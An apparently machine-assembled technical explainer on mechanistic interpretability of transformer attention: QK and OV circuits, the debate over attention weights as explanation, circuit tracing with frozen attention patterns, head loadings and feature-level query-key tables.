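# Explaining why a transformer attends where it does

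## Attention heads, scores and patterns

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, which lets the computation at one point in a text draw on information from other points. Attention produces a table of numbers showing, for each word, how much weight the model put on each earlier word. These weights are easy to plot, but it is much harder to explain why the model assigned them.

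### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. This embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position, a vector to which every later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of the vocabulary used here, treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it and write back into it by addition. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because everything enters by addition, an analyst can split the vector at any position into the embedding plus one contribution from each earlier component. Most attempts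 to explain attention use this decomposition at some point.

The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-3 (2020) repeats this pair 96 times. The model then converts the final vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and computes the probabilities for the next token from the logits.

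### From vectors to an attention pattern

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights, and the layer's output is simply the sum of what the heads write. Inside a head, three learned matrices multiply the residual stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ and give three shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

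An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each position. The position that reads is the *query position*, and a position it may read from is a *key position*. In a model that predicts the next token, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

For a query position $i$ and a key position $j$ the head computes an *attention score*:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

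The dot product in the numerator is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each vector. The division helps with training. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that dot products grow with the number of dimensions, and that very large ones push the next step into a region where the gradients, which training relies on, almost vanish.

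That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores for one query position into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_n e^{s_{in}}}$$

Suppose a head at one query position can read from three positions and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights sum to 1, so a position can gain weight only if others lose it, which complicates explanations of attention. The weights for all query positions together are the head's *attention pattern*.

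The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this arithmetic falls into two separable halves. The queries and keys affect the output only through the scores, and a score depends on the two residual stream vectors through a single matrix, since $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$. This is the *QK circuit*, summed up in $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. The *OV circuit*, summed up in $W_O W_V$, fixes what the head copies from an attended position and how it writes it. (For clarity they leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the bias terms, and layer normalisation, a rescaling that real models apply to the vector before a layer reads it.)

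*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates the split with a text that begins "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the QK circuit of a suitable head gives the position of "Sally" a high score. The OV circuit then copies information from that position into the stream at the second "Aunt", where it can raise the probability that the next word is "Sally".

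### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A score is a single number computed from vectors that are hard to interpret. A network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. They mostly address it by looking for *features* instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for one recognisable property, such as "this is about Michael Jordan".

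A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small, separate network that finds such directions. It learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of features from a large dictionary, and training pushes it to use only a few at a time. People work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and the difference is an error term that no feature accounts for.

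A *transcoder* has the same sparse form as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and produces that layer's output. Its features therefore imitate a computation instead of describing a state. Sawant and Krejčí give an example in which a "Michael Jordan" feature in one layer and a "sport" feature in another combine into something like "discussion about basketball". Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders to get a more readable model, though its attention patterns still come from the original.

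### Where, whether and why

Take the head at the second "Aunt" again. Where did it attend? The pattern answers that outright: to "Sally".

The model might have predicted "Sally" just as firmly without this head, because other heads did the same job or because what the head copied had little effect downstream. Checking this requires examining the values and the rest of the network, or intervening to see what changes.

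A further question is why the head attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting". Some property of the vector at the second "Aunt" and some property of the vector at "Sally" made their score high, and an explanation has to identify both properties and say where they came from. The rest of this report is about that question. Researchers have spent longer debating whether attention matters, though, and have debated it more, so it is easy to mistake their conclusions on that question for conclusions about attention in general.

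### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of that history dates from 2019 and concerns an older kind of network. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained mainly bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They challenged the common practice of highlighting the words with the most attention and presenting them as the reason for the prediction.

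"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to that word's input (its gradient), and how far the output moves if the word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Attention and gradients agreed at about 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and only about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. Replacing the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word on its own raised agreement on IMDB to about 0.65. A likely reason, which the paper suggests, is that in a recurrent network the vector at each position already mixes in information from all the other words, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on.

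Next they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had attended mostly to "waste" in "what a waste of time". An alternative set of weights emphasized "was" instead, and the output was 0.01 (very negative) with both sets. But changing the attention did change the output for hospital records that the model had classed as showing diabetes, where a few words are enough to identify the condition.

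Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation result convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had computed these weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that produces attention, so nobody had shown that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, writing that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

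They ran several tests of their own. One fixed attention to be uniform, to see whether the task needed it at all. For another, they trained complete adversarial models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They then imposed the attention weights from each source on a much simpler network that processes one word at a time, reasoning that weights carrying real information about the words should help it. The scores below are F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1.

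| Task | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (sentiment) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

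The LSTM performs almost as well without learned attention on the sentiment tasks. On two news-sorting tasks its score fell by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those two as test cases. The learned weights carry information, since they improve the simple network's performance on every task. The adversary's weights make its performance worse on every task except anemia, where the adversary's attention had stayed closer to the original.

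The same experiments also support the other side, more than the reply's title suggests. On IMDb, the adversarial model that produced the weights in the last column scored an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original, with a very different attention pattern. So a model can reach the same predictions while attending elsewhere, and the one true reason for a prediction can't be read off the weights. But neither paper examined why the attention layer had given "waste" a high score.

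Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, made explicit that the debate over attention as explanation was about which input words matter most to a prediction. They argued that saliency methods are better for finding these words because these methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights reflect one point in the middle. They added that studying the role of attention is still a justified research goal.

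*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the papers that followed in this dispute and found that much depends on the task. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, its attention has little effect, so this case is a poor test. In self-attention networks such as transformers, and in tasks with two texts such as translation, altering the learned attention weights clearly harms performance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still described the debate as inconclusive.

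For transformers, there is a more specific reason to distrust the weights as a measure of influence. The head's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by their weights, so a position's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that in BERT, a Google model from 2018, the separator tokens between passages get large weights but contribute little, because their transformed value vectors are short. In newer models, the first token of a text often gets a lot of attention. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that, across five open models, this token's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. In the example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, if the first position's value vector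 is a tenth as long as the other two, the contributions have relative sizes of 0.067, 0.24 and 0.09, so the most attended position contributes least.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested how much this matters. They ranked tokens by four measures of importance, blanked out the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked ones, and recorded how much worse Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and two other models became at predicting text. Raw attention was the worst guide. The best was a measure that multiplies the attention weight by the relative length of the value vector and by how well that vector's direction agrees with the layer's output. They left out tokens that behave like the first token, so the result is not just an effect of those. According to Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, the lasting effect of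 the dispute was that researchers stopped trusting plots as evidence of importance and began to remove heads and measure the damage.

### Is a plotted pattern already readable?

Some researchers would say that why a head attends where it does is a less pressing question than what it moves. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls the QK circuit the half of a head that is already legible, since "an attention pattern can be plotted and read directly", and considers the values the opaque part. This view has some merit, because someone auditing what information went from where to where can take the pattern as given and focus on what the head moved.

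But a plot records the outcome on only one text. Suppose the head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally". It may do so because "Sally" came right after an earlier "Aunt", or because "Sally" is the most recent name. If the text also mentioned "Uncle Bob" between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", the head would still attend to "Sally" for the first reason, but to "Bob" for the second. The original plot can't be used to predict which would happen. Oskin's design doesn't resolve this. It squeezes each value between 0 and 1, so that the value can be read as a detector for some property, but keeps the queries, the keys and the computation of the pattern exactly as in an ordinary transformer.

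## Attention patterns borrowed by a replacement model

A researcher can also record the attention pattern without explaining it, and use the record to explain everything else. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, takes this approach to draw a graph of the steps that led a model to its next word. The graph is informative on many prompts, but on others it leaves out most of what a reader would want to know, because that information is in the recorded pattern.

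### Swapping out the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

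Here $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ holds one reading direction, or encoder vector, for each feature, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The training penalizes the squared difference between this estimate and the real MLP output, and also penalizes having many features active at once.

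Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to many layers, which shortens the explanations. Models often strengthen the same piece of information layer after layer, and using a separate transcoder for each layer shows every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for another prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But a CLT has a different causal structure from the model it imitates. In the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers, and the CLT's graph doesn't show this.

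The *replacement model* is the original model with the CLT's estimates in place of its MLP outputs. Its attention layers still compute their own patterns, but from the altered residual stream. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens didn't inflate the result. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts and was wrong on the rest. Errors compound because each layer's features read a residual stream that earlier errors have altered, and the CLT wasn't trained on such streams.

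### An exact copy for one prompt

To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues built a separate *local replacement model* for each prompt instead of one that works for every text. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators. At each layer and position, they then add an error term to the CLT's estimate so that it equals the real MLP output. They also fix the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a write-up from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that the full replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstructions for the MLP outputs, while the local one keeps the original outputs by correcting for the error.

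On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. The error terms guarantee this by supplying whatever the features miss, so the match is no evidence that the replacement model uses the same internal mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

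The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outputs but no inputs, and sometimes they make up most of the nodes. One prompt used scrambled capital letters to ask for password-stealing code, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

### Why freezing makes influence add up

Ameisen and colleagues wanted each feature's activity to be a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. Attention prevents this because the attention weight depends on the same vectors that the head copies from.

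The head from earlier gave three positions scores of 2, 1 and 0, and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If one feature at the first position accounts for all of that position's score, removing it lowers the score to 0 and changes the weights to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The head now copies more than twice as much from the second and third positions, although nothing there has changed. The feature's contribution therefore can't be separated from what is at the other positions.

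When the attention pattern is frozen, the weights stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 even if the features change. The head's output is then a fixed weighted sum of the vectors it reads, so doubling one vector doubles its contribution and leaves the others unchanged. Freezing the normalization denominators makes the rescaling step linear too. The transcoder replaces the MLP, the remaining nonlinearity, with features that read and write linearly except for their own threshold.

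Once everything between two features is linear, the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a single number, drawn as an edge in the *attribution graph*:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad z_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $z_t$ is the number that the target compares with its threshold. If a feature's only incoming edges are 5, 2 and −1, then $z_t$ is exactly their sum, 6. The sources include features, error nodes and the embeddings of the input tokens.

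The edge weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of the contributions of every route from the source's output to the target's input. At each layer along a route, information either stays at its position or a head $h$ moves it from position $j$ to position $i$, which multiplies it by $A^h_{ij} W_O^h W_V^h$. A route's contribution is the product of these steps. The frozen attention pattern enters only through the numbers $A^h_{ij}$, and queries and keys do not appear in the calculation.

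Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the method prunes it. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes, and the pruned graph accounts for about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues trace the idea of freezing attention patterns to the 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues, who studied small transformers made only of attention layers. That paper proposed first understanding what a model does given its attention patterns, then studying the QK circuits to understand why it has those patterns. It also discussed extending the approach to MLP layers. Dunefsky and colleagues later combined frozen patterns with transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues built on both papers. They carried out the first step on a much larger scale and left the QK circuits for later.

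### "Sally" because of "Sally"

The consequences are easiest to see on this prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, completes with "Sally":

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

The attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features at the end of the prompt, and to the output "Sally". These edges are correct but almost useless as an explanation, because they don't show why the model output "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad", which also appeared earlier.

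The first "Aunt" plays no role in the graph. The graph would include the edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" whether the head was matching the repeated "Aunt" or just picking the most recent name. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the result could count as a step backwards, since earlier methods had explained this behaviour in two-layer models. Their graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model knew that option was right.

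Sometimes the gap is harder to notice. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which the graph can't show. So a word with no edges in the graph may still have a large effect on the output.

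The usual quality scores don't measure this either. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from input to output that travels only through nodes other than error nodes. The *completeness score* also gives partial credit. On one example prompt, the 10-million-feature CLT scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for separate transcoders. But an edge that passes through a frozen pattern involves no error node, so the edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" counts as fully explained. Better transcoders raise the scores without solving this problem. For instance, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a cross-layer design that beats its per-layer counterpart by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness, but its graph nodes are still only embeddings, features, errors and the output.

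### Experiments that can't move attention

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues suppress a group of features, often by flipping the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph. During these tests, they hold the attention patterns at their values from the run without suppression.

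Attention patterns are constants in the local replacement model, so erasing every "Aunt" feature at both positions would not change the weight each head gives "Sally". Freezing the patterns in the original model too makes the comparison fair, but then the experiment cannot reveal that a feature affected attention. It also makes part of the test nearly automatic, because if a graph has an edge from one feature to another, and everything between them is linear and frozen, suppressing the source is almost certain to lower the target. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is the downstream effects.

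Their broader measure of faithfulness has the same restriction. They disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the agreement got considerably worse over further layers. Both models had frozen attention, so the comparison leaves out any disagreement about where heads would have attended.

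In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt Sally" by altering what certain heads read. When they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They think that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers start attending in its place. Freezing the patterns prevents this compensation, so it can make a handful of heads look more essential than they are.

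### Which heads carried the edge?

Kamath and colleagues identify two questions the graph doesn't answer: which attention heads carried an edge, and why those heads attended where they did. An edge between features at different positions has to pass through at least one head, but the graph adds all the heads together, so a reader can't tell which ones carried it. Knowing the heads would still not explain why they attended where they did.

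Finding which heads carry an edge in a transcoder graph is hard because the edge can span many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a piece of information has 13 options at each layer, since it can stay put or go through one of the heads. Two layers give 169 combinations, five give 371,293, and ten give about 138 billion, without counting the positions where a route might stop on the way. A single backward pass through the network (the procedure that training uses to get gradients) can compute an edge's total weight because it merges the routes as it goes, but splitting that total back into separate routes soon takes too much computation. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, as their features are also many layers apart. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search might pick out the important routes, but they did not build one.

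If a route passes through a head in layer 4 and another in layer 9, both heads carried the information, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

Their solution, which they call checkpointing, is to put features at every layer so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. They tried three versions. One replaces attention layers with multi-token transcoders. Another keeps the MLP transcoders and adds SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer. The version they adopted trains an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and measures the influence of each feature on the features one layer up. All three turn a chain of heads into a chain of edges with readable features in between.

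They chose residual-stream SAEs because, in the other two versions, the errors of the substitute parts accumulate in the stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominate the attributions. An SAE on the residual stream starts again from the model's real activations at each layer.

This choice gives up some advantages of transcoder graphs. Without a transcoder replacing the MLP, influence through an MLP layer is no longer linear, so Kamath and colleagues have to estimate it with gradients. These estimates may hold only for the given prompt, or may not be interpretable at all. The SAE's encoder also serves only to determine which features are active, whereas a transcoder's encoder is part of the replacement model's computation. Because edges connect only adjacent layers, information that persists through the model needs a node at every layer, which brings back the long chains that cross-layer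 transcoders had removed.

### Head loadings

With edges limited to one layer, each edge is the sum of a part that went through attention, a part that went through the MLP and a part that stayed in the residual stream. The attention part splits cleanly by head:

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The source feature has activation $a_s$, direction $v_s$ and position $p_s$, and the target has $a_t$, $v_t$ and $p_t$. The matrices $O_h$ and $V_h$ are the head's $W_O$ and $W_V$, so $O_h V_h v_s$ is what the head would write after reading the source feature. Multiplying by $v_t^{\top}$ measures how far this points in the target's direction. The last factor is the head's attention weight on the source position. Each term of the sum is one head's *loading* on the edge.

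In a toy example, the residual stream has only two numbers. A "Sally" feature at the first "Sally" has direction (1, 0) and activation 4, and a "say Sally" feature at the second "Aunt" has direction (0, 1) and activation 2. Head A's matrices turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.5), whose dot product with (0, 1) is 0.5. If head A gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.6, its loading is 4 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4. Two other heads in the same layer have the made-up values below.

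| Head | $v_t^{\top} O_h V_h v_s$ | Attention weight on "Sally" | Loading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.40 | 80% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 12% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 8% |

Head B attended to "Sally" most strongly but carried little of this edge, because hardly any of what it copied pointed towards "say Sally". Head C would have carried the most if it had attended to "Sally" as strongly, but it put very little attention there. Someone choosing heads by their attention plots would have started with head B. A head's loading is negative when its output points away from the target feature, so shares can be misleading if large positive and negative loadings cancel.

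In Claude 3.5 Haiku, roughly 3 to 10% of the heads had high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt". That is still a lot of heads for one short completion, but it considerably reduces the number whose attention needs explaining.

Loadings alone can explain an answer when the features can't. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they asked whether a banana is red, it answered "No". In both cases, features on the word "banana" fed strongly into the features behind the answer. The "banana" features differed slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that would explain the opposite answers. However, one set of heads carried the edges when the colour was right, and a different set carried them when it was wrong.

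Head A's share is large partly because its weight on "Sally" was 0.6, but the loading formula takes that weight as given. The loadings identify which attention scores to examine, by layer, head, query position and key position. Kamath and colleagues then break each score down into contributions from pairs of features. For "Aunt Sally", they find heads that attend to names, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

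### Attention in the open-source tools

Kamath and colleagues ended their July 2025 paper by inviting others to add attention to the open-source software for attribution graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe that software's main library, *circuit-tracer*, which implements the March 2025 method for models of up to 14 billion parameters, with the attention patterns frozen. They acknowledge that the resulting graphs often miss features that matter for attention, and they list attribution from attention patterns among their planned additions.

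The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University announced "complete replacement models", which replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs, on 12 February 2026, according to the page for its software library, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. By April, the interpretability website Neuronpedia could generate circuit-tracing graphs with attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Neuronpedia's release page, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, describes a separate type of node for attention. Selecting one shows the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to where it attends. These nodes represent learned substitute units, not the model's own heads, so they explain something somewhat different from what head loadings explain.

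The circuit-tracer update in the same April post added support for another kind of transcoder and for loading features from local files, but nothing for attention. Work built on the library has kept the original method. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which appeared in August, builds its attribution graphs with circuit-tracer and still treats the attention computations as constants.

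## The query-key matrix read from the weights

An attention pattern is specific to one prompt, but the weight matrices used to compute it are the same for every prompt, and anyone with the weights can inspect them without running the model. If we could read the QK matrix of a head that attends to "Sally", we would know which properties of "Aunt" and "Sally" the head was matching and what it would do on other texts.

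### A table of token pairs

Without the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

This function takes two vectors and returns a score that is linear in each when the other is fixed, which makes it a *bilinear form*. Doubling the query-side vector doubles the score, and if that vector is a sum of two parts, the score is the sum of what each part would get alone. The entries of $W_{QK}$ can't be interpreted directly, because its rows and columns correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no individual meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get a model that behaves identically. Reading the matrix therefore requires vectors whose meaning is already known.

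A one-layer transformer without MLPs supplies them. Nothing has written to the stream before the heads read it, so the vector at each position is just the embedding of the token there. If $W_E$ holds the embeddings and $t_i$ is a list with a 1 in the place of token $i$ and 0 everywhere else, then $x_i = W_E t_i$, and

$$s_{ij} = (W_E t_i)^{\top} W_{QK} (W_E t_j) = t_i^{\top} \left(W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E\right) t_j$$

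The matrix in the brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ select a single entry. The entry in row "Aunt" and column "Sally" is the score that the head gives whenever "Aunt" is the query token and "Sally" is the key token (ignoring position for now).

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "Aunt" at (1, 0), "Sally" at (0, 1) and "visiting" at (0.5, 0), and suppose

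$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying "Aunt" into this matrix from the left gives (0, 3). With "Aunt" as the query, the score is therefore 3 for the key "Sally" and 0 for the key "visiting". With "Sally" as the query and "Aunt" as the key, the score is only 1. The two scores can differ because the table doesn't have to be symmetric.

The OV circuit expands in the same way into $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_U$ maps a residual stream vector to logits. Each entry of this table is how much the head raises the logit of one token when it attends only to another. Together, the two tables involve three tokens: the source the head attends to, the destination it attends from, and the output whose probability changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a *skip-trigram* and write it as [source]… [destination][out].

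They found many skip-trigrams by searching their models' tables for large entries. When "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token was "K", one head raised the logit for "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Other skip-trigrams come from how the tokenizer splits words. "Ralph" with a space before it is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit for "alph". Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for this kind of copying, and the QK table limited it to places where the copied token was a plausible continuation.

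### Keep in bay

The tables also exposed a kind of mistake. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

The reason is that the head's effect on an output token is a product of two numbers. The attention weight depends on the source and the destination, and the OV entry depends on the source and the output. (The weight also depends on what else is in the text.) Say the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and the OV entries from "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay":

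| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

"Mind" gets 4/3 as much as "bay" in both rows. No choice of the four numbers can make "mind" rank higher after "in" and "bay" rank higher after "at", because the head copies the same thing from "keep" to every position. A second head that attends to "keep" only from "at" could correct the balance, but this would use up a head. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the error is a good trade-off for the model overall. They saw it often, and it is a rare case where someone could predict a language model's odd behaviour from its weights alone.

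### Why the table is hard to use

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, and every head has two such matrices. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The method of computation is fully understood, but there are too many entries for anyone to keep in mind. An entry can also mislead, since a head may have a weight of zero for an important pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair.

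Another problem, specific to the QK table, is that entries in different rows aren't comparable, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalize them. The softmax responds only to differences between the scores in one row. If a query token's row contains 5 for every key, then in a text with eleven possible keys, each gets 9% of the attention. If another query token's row has 1 for "keep" and −4 for everything else, "keep" gets 94% in the same text. Sorting the whole table by size would put all the 5s far above the 1 for "keep", even though only the 1 concentrates attention on a particular token. Even within a row, the attention a token receives depends on the other tokens in the text, so a one-layer model does more than look up skip-trigrams.

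### Features in place of tokens

In a deeper model, a head reads more than the token's embedding, and the natural replacement for token embeddings is features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah gave a theoretical restatement of the 2021 framework in terms of features. If X is a feature, let prev(X) be the feature "X was present at the previous token" and say(X) the feature that makes the model output something with property X. A copying head's OV circuit then maps X to say(X), and a previous-token head's OV circuit maps X to prev(X). An induction head finds what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and Olah describes its QK circuit as matching X at the query with prev(X) at the key.

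This also explains why token tables worked in small models. Embeddings act roughly like simple features of the earliest layers, and the rows of $W_U$ act roughly like the say(X) features of the last layers. The matrices in *Circuits Updates* are expectations about how such heads look, and it contains no measured tables.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) similarly extends the skip-trigram to features. It takes features from before and after an attention layer and writes the head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features. Each term works like a rule that matches a template "[a] … [b]" in the input and makes some output feature more or less likely.

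In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed feature tables for three open models. They took SAE features from the residual stream after one layer and multiplied each feature's direction by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. The table entry $s_{i,j}$ is the dot product of feature $i$'s query and feature $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. When the model runs on an input, the attention score includes the sum over all feature pairs of $s_{i,j}$ times both features' activations, plus terms from biases and from whatever the SAE misses.

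To find features with a special role in attention, Liu and Deng applied a softmax to each row, as if every feature in the dictionary were a key competing for the query's attention. A feature is a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, its ten favourite keys together get more than 95% of its attention. A feature is a *key hub* if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% on average. These are the shares of all features that qualified, averaged over layers, along with the shares under looser thresholds:

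| Model | Query specialists (over 95%) | Same, over 50% | Key hubs (over 25%) | Same, over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.54% | 59.29% | 2.90% | 8.88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.82% | 72.84% | 6.15% | 17.52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.75% | 21.14% | 0.85% | 2.15% |

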